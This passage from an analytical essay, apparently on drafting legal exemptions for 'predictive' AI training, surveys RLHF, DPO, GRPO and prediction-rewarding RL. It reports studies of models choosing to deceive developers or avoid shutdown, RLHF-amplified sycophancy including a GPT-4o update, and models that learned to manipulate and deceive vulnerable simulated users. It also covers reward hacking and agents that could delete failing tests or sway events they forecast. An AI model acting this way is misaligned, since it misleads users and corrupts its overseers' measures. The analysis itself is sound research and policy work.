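Developers may already have put agent records into pretraining, so these results don't show how base models behave without them. The best evidence for that is Qin and colleagues' own model, which repaired 10.15% of the faults before training on any trajectories. Other developers are moving agent training earlier. *APTBench* (2025) provides a benchmark for guiding agentic ability during pretraining, on the grounds that changing a model's core skills afterwards is expensive and often works poorly. *MidTool* (2026) adds tool use to two small base models before any post-training.

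It is hard to predict how good an agent a base model will become after fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) measured skills such as keeping track of changes to a file, and found that they improved when developers added suitable data late in pretraining. But the scores did not correlate closely enough with performance after fine-tuning to guide decisions about the training recipe. A regulator would have the same difficulty setting a threshold for base-model test scores.

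Evidence on deception is much thinner. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, each with one acceptable option and one misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One question was whether an AI designing its successor would secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

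| Pretraining text | Misaligned choice, questions with matching synthetic documents | Misaligned choice, questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of any inclination to deceive, but the drop to 9% is much more informative. The added stories made up about 1% of the training text. All four models had the same loss function, so an inspector who looked only at that could not have told them apart. However, the models were choosing between written options, and nobody observed a base model carrying out a deception over many steps.

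### Whether a simulated agent keeps its goals

A defender of the exemption could answer that these agents are temporary. *On the functional self of LLMs* argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people or processes it predicts. If that is right, its goals disappear when the text ends, and it won't pursue any goal across conversations.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports a test that supports this. A user's message promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and the model completed the sentence announcing the result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model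 stayed close to 50–50.

An important limitation of the test is that Marks and colleagues chose the tasks according to what the *post-trained* model likes and dislikes. The result is good evidence that the base model doesn't share those preferences, but it could have others that the test didn't cover. Marks and colleagues leave open how much agency lies outside the simulated characters, though they note that researchers usually regard base models as having none.

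Base models also have trouble keeping to a goal within a single task. In Qin and colleagues' main test, Qwen's base model repaired 281 of the 500 faults at least once in eight attempts, but only 67 in all eight. After a failed test, it made a valid new edit in 32% of cases, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. The two versions used different scaffolding, so post-training may not explain the whole gap. The results suggest that post-training makes an existing routine more reliable, although researchers disagree about whether RL also adds new abilities.

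A goal can still last outside the model. Scaffolding can store an instruction in a file, put it at the top of every prompt and restart the model whenever it stops. The parameters then don't need to encode a lasting preference, because the goal is stored in the file. The defender's answer therefore fails if the law is about harmful autonomous software.

Pretraining can also leave tendencies that persist through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models identical post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a character might recur because a model's internal states may contain stable regions that correspond to coherent sets of dispositions. That remains a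 hypothesis, and a recurring disposition is weaker than a goal that the model pursues across conversations. Even though a base model has no fixed character, the choice of training text can make some later characters much more likely than others.

### What the loss function alone lets through

A trading company could record a billion of its employees' decisions, delete those that lost money, and train a model to predict the rest. Selecting the data this way would steer the model towards profit, even though the only training objective would be next-token prediction. An exemption for models trained only to predict text would cover this training run just as it would cover training on an encyclopaedia. It would also cover instruction fine-tuning and training on transcripts written by an agent that had learned through RL.

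The same definition would leave some harmless predictors subject to the limits. For example, it would not cover a weather model that forecasts temperatures by minimising squared error, because the model does not predict tokens. A drafter could fix this by referring to prediction error in general, but that change would not address the case of the trading company.

Restricting the data would help more. The exemption could exclude records that a developer collected, generated or selected to teach a system to act. This restriction would apply to the trading company and to the trajectories in Qin and colleagues' third stage, and the dataset's history would provide most of the evidence. Excluding all records of action would go too far, because ordinary web text is full of chess games, recipes and help-forum threads in which people type commands to fix a computer. Tice and colleagues' filter, which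 targeted only discussion of AI and menacing non-human characters, flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. A filter for every description of people pursuing goals would leave little useful training data.

Even with the narrower restriction, the exemption would cover a base model that can repair some software faults when connected to a command line. Connecting the model involves no training, so a definition based on the loss function would never apply to that step.

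## Fine-tuning on human preferences

After instruction fine-tuning, developers usually train an assistant on judgements of which of two answers is better. An exemption that excluded this stage would cover few of the models people use every day. A drafter who included this stage would have to explain why training a model to write what readers like counts as prediction.

### From paired comparisons to a reward

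The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. One public dataset from Anthropic contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in such a pair.

The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply a rater would choose. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

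$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict a 50–50 split between raters, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. Taken alone, this step is as predictive as training a weather model.

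Reinforcement learning comes in at the next step, where the reward model scores new replies from the language model. The developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model π₀:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

D is the same kind of divergence that appeared in the pretraining loss, and β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model could end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

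The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, the first with an original probability of 0.7 and a reward of 0, the second with a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the first reply keeps its weight of 0.7, while the second gets 0.3 × e², or about 2.22. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives the second reply a probability of about 0.76. A heavier penalty, with β at 5, would raise it only to 0.34, while a lighter one, with β at 0.1, would raise it above 0.999.

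### The same optimum without reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also works backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be recovered from the best policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model removes the reward model altogether and leaves a loss that depends only on the language model:

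$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y_w is the reply the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the two-reply example, the loss starts at 0.69 because the model still matches π₀ and so gives each possible rater choice a probability of 50%. If raters chose the second reply in 73% of comparisons, training lowers the average loss to its minimum of 0.58. At that point the model gives the second reply a probability of 0.76, the same as with RLHF.

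The match between RLHF and DPO requires raters' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) also requires that the reward model can represent the true reward, that the language model can represent the best policy, and that both methods have unlimited data and optimise perfectly. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. This second case is realistic, since one well-known system used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to score the outputs of a language model of 175 billion.

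Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF-style methods have generally performed better in later comparisons. It suggests that judging a reply is often easier than writing one, so it helps to first train a model to judge replies. A developer barred from using RL would therefore probably lose some quality by switching to DPO, but could still make an assistant.

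That makes "reinforcement learning" a poor term for a legal limit. Schuett's sample definition refers to reward signals and a policy that maximises them. An inspector would find both in RLHF code, but DPO code contains only a classification loss on a fixed dataset. The sample clause on training objectives would even exempt DPO, because raters' recorded choices are data that existed before the training run.

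Fixing the dataset in advance is also a limited safeguard. Shi and colleagues analyse an online version of DPO, in which pairs of replies can come from the model as it trains. A developer could get a similar effect by dividing training into many short runs, each using comparisons that raters finished the day before. Each run's dataset would be fixed before it began, but the series as a whole would still reward whatever raters liked in the latest model's replies.

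A clause that excludes data containing ratings of a model's outputs would treat RLHF and DPO alike, but it would also rule out a program that only predicts which of two machine translations readers will find clearer. The law could avoid this by letting developers use ratings to train a model that outputs predicted ratings, but not a model that writes the kind of reply the raters judged. The reward model used in RLHF would then qualify as a predictor, but an assistant trained with either method would not.

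### Methods in use in 2026

Developers now rely less on human comparisons than the standard account suggests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards a program can check, such as tests of computer code, have become the standard. For open-ended work, it cites reports from DeepSeek and the Kimi team on rubrics, where a language model checks each reply against a written list of criteria. It also reports that RL takes a growing share of training computation, in some cases as much as pretraining or more. The paper summarizes published work, so it doesn't cover what developers keep private, but it suggests that a drafter should not treat RL as a small finishing step.

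A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to one prompt, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If one reply in a group of four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the first gets +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The same code works whether the score comes from a reward model, a rubric or a program. A law that referred to training on "human feedback" would not cover training on a rubric, even though a rubric can reward the same flattering reply that a human rater would have chosen.

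### Whether penalised RLHF is a form of inference

A developer might accept that RLHF is RL and still claim that it is prediction. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) provides the mathematics for this claim. It treats the original model as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence, so the optimal model is a Bayesian posterior. In the two-reply example, the second reply starts with a probability of 30%, the evidence favours it by about 7.4 to 1, and Bayes' rule raises its probability to 76%.

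Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, and their case goes beyond relabelling a formula. Without the penalty, the model would collapse into a single reply even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. Other methods that minimise a divergence produce comparable results, though they are not equivalent to RL. Korbak and colleagues were not writing about legislation, but a company's lawyers could point out that Scientist AI also applies Bayes' rule, and ask why the law should exempt one posterior and not the other.

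Scientist AI weighs theories by how well they account for recorded observations. In RLHF, as Korbak and colleagues state, the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal for the chosen reward, which nobody has observed. A developer who wants different behaviour can therefore change the evidence by choosing a different reward. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the posterior from 76% to over 99.9% without any new opinions from raters.

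The fine-tuned assistant's probabilities are also no longer forecasts. Its 76% is only the rate at which it will give the second reply, whereas the reward model's 73% is a prediction about raters that we can check by asking more of them. A statute that exempts systems because they "output probabilities" should therefore require that those probabilities estimate something other than the system's own behaviour.

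The argument would also exempt too much. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of steps an agent takes during a task. By the same reasoning, a trading agent trained for profit with a drift penalty would also be performing Bayesian inference, and few people who want limits on agents would accept an exemption that covered it.

Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and acknowledge that it does not explain some regularities in RLHF experiments. The developer's argument also depends on the penalty, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. A legal status that depended on one term in the code would mean little if developers could remove the term and get much the same model.

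### The case that single-reply training is only weakly agentic

A better defence of preference fine-tuning is that it rewards very little of what makes agents worrying. In standard RLHF, the reward depends only on the conversation so far and one reply. If that reply leads the user to come back tomorrow or buy something next week, the reward does not change. Training therefore does not reward the model for accepting a lower score now in return for a higher one later, which is a large part of what people mean by planning. Riedl and Desai, whose definition of an agent already excludes a chatbot without tools, describe this stage as changing how probable certain responses are.

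*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of assistants to endorse a user's false belief. It uses the same formula for the optimum to show that this behaviour increases exactly when endorsing replies tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than other replies under the original model. If raters like being agreed with, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and RL makes agreement more common. Suppose the second reply in the example endorses a false belief. Training raises its probability from 30% to 76%, even though nothing after the reply is rewarded. If the original model had been surer of the facts and given that reply a probability of only 1%, the same reward would raise it to only about 7%.

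OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2025. An update to GPT-4o, released from 25 April, made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said its changes had together weakened its main reward signal, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

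The most worrying result comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which used RL to train language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An inspector who sampled a hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem.

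None of this requires a long-range plan, and the process can be crude. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a reward model scored highly, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising while quality on a separate test fell. This looks much more like blindly amplifying a quirk than pursuing a goal. In the simulated-user experiments, however, the models adapted their tactics to the user, which comes closer to selecting an action for its expected outcome.

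The coin-toss test that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude also suggests that an assistant can have consistent preferences that its base model does not share. Post-training includes more than preference fine-tuning, so the test can't establish which part was responsible. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume an assistant has no preferences just because its training method scores one reply at a time.

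"Weakly agentic" is therefore a fair description for a law aimed at systems that scheme over long periods, provided the scores come from paid raters or a fixed reward model. The description is much less reassuring for a law meant to protect users from manipulation, because a single reply can flatter or mislead someone. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that the short horizon contributes to the problem, because raters who see one session favour agreement and reassurance even when these harm the user later.

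### Rewards that reach past the reply

Some developers train chatbots on rewards that come later in the conversation. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot that learns by RL to draw information out of simulated users. It gains reward when a user supplies the target information and loses reward when a user refuses or becomes annoyed. Training credits each message with later rewards, so it can reinforce a friendly remark that gains nothing immediately. A rule that exempted only training on single-reply rewards would correctly deny this chatbot the exemption.

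The same rule would fail against a method that Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta and describe in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They deploy a model, record complete conversations, and note how each one ended. They then train a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far and one candidate reply, the total reward that will follow. They run ordinary single-reply RL against those predictions, deploy the new model, and repeat the process.

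Suppose a shop's records show that 2% of customers buy something after a plain answer to their question and 6% after a reply that first asks about their budget. The reward model scores the replies 0.02 and 0.06, and training favours the second, even though the sale comes several messages later. The RL code still scores one reply at a time and contains nothing about later turns. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, each round of training improves results over the whole conversation. In six simulated negotiation settings, their method beat single-turn and multi-turn alternatives. They also suggest trials with real users, counting purchases as the outcome.

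Engagement would be an obvious reward for a company that sells subscriptions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. Romance may not have caused the extra length, but a reward model that learned to predict length from those logs would still give romantic replies a higher score.

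Training on long-term rewards does not always work well. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to make users of a supportive chatbot keep returning. Training directly for predicted retention raised it less than half as much as training for a mixture of more immediate signals. The comparison relied on predictions for simulated conversations, so it is weak evidence of how real users would respond. The result still suggests another gap in a rule based on horizon, since a company could pursue retention by rewarding short-term behaviour correlated with it.

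An inspector therefore has to check both what the reward model learned to predict and how many replies the RL code scores. A repaired clause might read: "No score may depend on anything that happens after the reply, directly or through a model trained to predict it, except the judgement of an outside reader who has seen only the conversation up to that point." This would exclude the shop's sales score and users' thumbs-up ratings, but allow RLHF and DPO with paid raters. The law would be clearer if it made this a separate exemption for single-reply fine-tuning instead of calling the resulting model a predictor.

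The evidence would include the reward model's training labels and the raters' written instructions. A company could tell its raters to choose the reply that seems more likely to keep a customer subscribed, and the dataset would still contain only outside readers' judgements of single replies.

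## Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Reasoning RL needs no raters, because a program checks the model's solution to a problem in mathematics, logic or programming against a stored answer or a set of tests. This closes most of the loophole that raters' instructions left open, since a company can't hide a preference for loyal subscribers in the answer key to an algebra problem. But a drafter now has to classify training that plainly uses RL code, even though the reward may only measure whether the model was right. In some versions, the model is rewarded for correctly predicting the next word of a text.

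### One update, step by step

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example, R1-Zero. This model started from a base model and learned by GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. It wrote 16 answers to each question and earned reward for a correct final answer and for using the required format. The software did not score the reasoning itself. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

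Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's formula turns each reward r into an advantage A by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. In a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of answering correctly, one update with a step size of 1 would raise the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 34%. Real training makes much smaller changes to billions of parameters.

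If only one answer in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the model would get no useful signal from the question.

A statute shouldn't copy this formula, because its details vary and change. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the same standard deviation as the example. Another common convention divides by seven instead of eight when computing it, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had stopped dividing by the standard deviation, according to its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

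### When the model only writes an answer

A model that learns to write proofs this way is an agent in the usual RL sense, since it has a policy and receives rewards. It is not an agent under Riedl and Desai's definition, because it changes nothing outside its own text. The consequence test drawn from the Scientist AI proposal also permits this training. The checker uses only the proof and the problem, so the score does not depend on whether anyone reads the proof.

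That result is reasonable for a law about systems that act on the world, but less so for a law meant to prevent long-range planning. R1-Zero's responses could run to 65,536 tokens, and the correctness reward depended only on the final answer. Training therefore reinforced early steps because they led to correct final answers, including detours such as testing a special case or rechecking a doubtful line. DeepSeek reports that the responses grew longer and included more checking and revision, although nobody had written those habits into the reward. A system that selects steps for their expected outcome is an agent, even if that outcome is only a correct number.

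Some evidence suggests that skill at reasoning does not by itself make a model a competent agent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on difficult reasoning tasks without any records of tool use. After both models received the same introductory training for agents, it did much worse than one of Alibaba's Qwen base models on most agent tasks. Adding tool-use data narrowed the gap. The two models differed in other ways, and the reasoning training came before any RL, so this is only indirect evidence about reasoning RL.

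In a closer comparison, *BIRD-RL* (2026) trained a model to resolve problems in data systems, first by imitation, then by reasoning RL, and finally by RL with tools. Leaving out the last stage lowered the model's score by only 0.33 points on problems that resembled ordinary queries, but by 9.33 points on management problems, where the model had to test hypotheses and revise its work as the system changed.

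### When the environment includes tools and files

*SENTINEL* (2026) defines agentic RL as training through many steps of interaction with an environment that executes the model's actions. The model calls a tool, receives the result, and selects its next action. *GLM-5* (2026) describes RL on long interactions as a way to improve planning and self-correction.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning problems and agent tasks in a single GRPO stage, which also included alignment training. It used rules to score the outcomes of the reasoning and agent tasks. The agent tasks included 24,667 software repairs and 50,275 searches that used real tools, and 4,417 tasks in artificial environments. In one of these, the model had to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, within a budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. A program checked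 the finished plan, much as it might check a proof.

An inspector who read only the training algorithm could not tell these tasks apart. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) used the same code and configuration to train models to repair software, search the web, and operate shopping and banking applications, changing only the task specification. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes training separate expert models for mathematics, coding and agent tasks. A regulator could restrict only the agent expert, but DeepSeek then trains a single model to match all the experts.

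The training environment is a better criterion for a drafter to use than the algorithm. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of coding task. In one, the model writes a program and hidden tests score it. In the other, the model inspects logs, runs tests, edits files and submits a repair. A clause could say, "RL is agentic if, during an attempt, software carries out an output of the model and returns the result to the model." This would also settle whether running the model's code on a sealed computer counts as an effect on the world. Tests that run once, after the model has finished, only check its text, but tests are part of an environment if the model can read their results and act on them, even if no outside system is connected.

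The clause would catch some harmless training. DeepSeek-V3.2's training included 5,908 tasks that let the model run code while solving problems in mathematics, logic and data science. Running a few lines of Python to check an integral involves little if any agency. An exception could cover calculation tools that have no network connection, cannot write files, and keep no data between calls. Many data-science tasks need tools that do not meet these conditions, so the exception would be narrow.

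Interaction can also let a model alter how it is scored. When a program compares a final number with a stored answer, the model can exploit the score only through what it writes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large RL runs, but that exploitation produces bad text that scores well. A software agent with write access to its tests could delete a test it fails. Training would then reinforce an action because of its effect on a file, which the consequence test is meant to exclude. An exemption for any interactive training should therefore require a grader that the model cannot alter.

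### Reinforcement learning that rewards correct prediction

The hardest case for a drafter is RL that rewards predictive accuracy. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turns ordinary text into RL problems. The model receives the start of a passage, such as "Electric force grows with charge", reasons about how it might continue, and guesses the next token. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight attempts at each token.

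Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They skipped tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. The table gives the results on held-out mathematics text.

| Model and way of predicting | Easier tokens | Hardest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 20.43% |
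| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.41% |
| After the new training, reasoning first | 45.11% | 23.75% |

The trained model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, also rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. These gains are modest, and the prediction test used the same kind of text as the training, so the results give little evidence about predicting other kinds of writing.

A reward for matching the text also differs from the pretraining loss. Suppose the next word is "size" 60% of the time and "distance" 40% of the time. Pretraining favours a model that assigns exactly those probabilities. In Dong and colleagues' method, always guessing "size" earns 0.6 on average, while guessing each word at its real frequency earns 0.52. The method rewards the best single guess, so lawmakers who exempted training for accurate probabilities would have good grounds to exclude it.

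NVIDIA's method avoids this problem. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a short thought before it predicts the next token of an existing text. The reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here c is the thought, x_t is the actual next token, and p̄ is the probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If a thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. But the code contains no ordinary next-token loss and updates the model only through the tokens of its thoughts.

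This training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After both versions received identical post-training, the gap narrowed, with scores of 42.5 and 39.9 respectively. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8 to 61.3 on average, although its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6 to 57.2.

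Both techniques are agentic under a test of method, because the software scores the model's own outputs and reinforces the better ones. Under a test of purpose, they are predictive, because the reward measures how well the model predicts text that existed before the training run. The test of purpose has the stronger case for RLP, since it would be strange to restrict RLP and exempt pretraining when both reduce the same error on the same text. However, RLP rewards a thought only for what it leads to, so it could encourage the same kind of internal planning as R1-Zero's training.

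The purpose test would also allow more than its supporters might expect. When the hidden token in Dong and colleagues' method is the final answer to a mathematics problem, the reward is nearly the same as R1-Zero's. A developer could turn almost any exam into a prediction task by printing the answers after the questions. A developer could do the same with the trading company's log of profitable decisions, so the purpose test would also need the restriction on data collected or selected to teach a system to act.

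### Forecasting real events

Other developers use RL to train models to forecast elections, prices and similar events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gives one probability p for each event and receives the reward

$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasting. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average, whereas a forecast of 100% earns −0.30. The model therefore does best by reporting the real probability.

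*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but that models may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100% after enough training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often events occurred. The survey also warns that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

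For a drafter, the important question is whether the outcome was fixed before the model made its forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses questions that have already been resolved, and proves that the best possible forecasts maximise the reward as long as no information about the outcome leaks to the model. Nothing the model writes can change a past outcome, so this training passes the consequence test. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses events that have not yet happened. The model searches the web, makes a forecast, and receives its reward once the result is known. The paper treats search queries as actions, and reports that forecasts improved over successive days of training.

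As in the bank example, a model trained on open questions could also raise its score by making the event easier to forecast. The highest average reward for an event with probability p is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at 50% and about −0.05 at 95%. An agent that could raise an event's probability from 50% to 95% would gain about 0.20 without becoming any better at judging evidence. It would have little opportunity to do this with a search tool, but might have plenty with an email or trading account.

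| Training run | Test of method | Test of purpose | Can an output change the result that determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero on mathematics | Agentic | Disputed | No |
| *Reinforcement Pre-Training* and *RLP* | Agentic | Predictive | No |
| *AlphaBet*, on resolved questions | Agentic | Predictive | No |
| *FutureWorld*, on open questions | Agentic | Predictive | Possibly, if forecasts or searches influence people |
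| *DeepSeek-V3.2* on software repair | Agentic | Agentic | Yes, by changing files |

A clause that allowed RL for prediction could require that "the reward measures accuracy about facts that no output of the model could influence, and any tools only retrieve information." This would allow AlphaBet's training and both next-token methods. FutureWorld's developers would have to keep forecasts private until the events were over, and even then they might struggle to prove that the model's outputs had not influenced the events.

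### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

The value of restricting RL depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

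A two-problem example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But over 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the RL model never solves.

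A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the RL model's answers were already quite probable under the base model. By contrast, training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one did increase the range of problems the small model could solve.

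*ProRL*, a paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues cited in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), argues the opposite, that longer RL training expands what a model can solve by reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts Yue and colleagues' account of standard RL but claims that a better sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Its explanation follows from the GRPO formula. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct answer to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 34%.

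These findings can be reconciled. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result, and suggest that interaction with an environment over many turns might. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an enormous number of attempts, so any boundary on what a model can do depends on how many attempts a researcher allows. The evidence fits the view that ordinary reasoning RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, while longer or better-planned training can sometimes add to them.

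If RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining, a law that doesn't restrict pretraining doesn't restrict those abilities either. Anyone with a base model and an automatic checker could generate 128 answers and keep one that passes, with no further training. But restricting RL could still hold back dependable agents, even if RL never taught a model anything new, because an agent has to succeed many times in a row. If each step of a 50-step task succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

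If RL creates new abilities, restricting it is more effective and exempting pretraining is less risky. But exempting RL with predictive rewards is more dangerous, because a developer could use that exemption to build new planning skills while formally training a predictor.

On either view, pretraining may not stay separate from RL. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that its developers put step-by-step records from their own RL runs into the pretraining data. It also reports that a base model pretrained on agent data learned more stably in later RL and reached a higher level of performance. If a law left pretraining unrestricted whatever the source of the data, a developer could use next-token prediction alone to pass on what one model had learned through restricted RL to the next model.

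## Training on data the model generated itself

A developer can use next-token prediction to reinforce a model's own successes as well as to copy another model's. The model writes many outputs, a program scores them, the developer deletes the failures, and the model trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text. The training software uses only the pretraining loss, so an inspector who read only the loss code would classify the run as predictive.

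### Generate, score, keep, train

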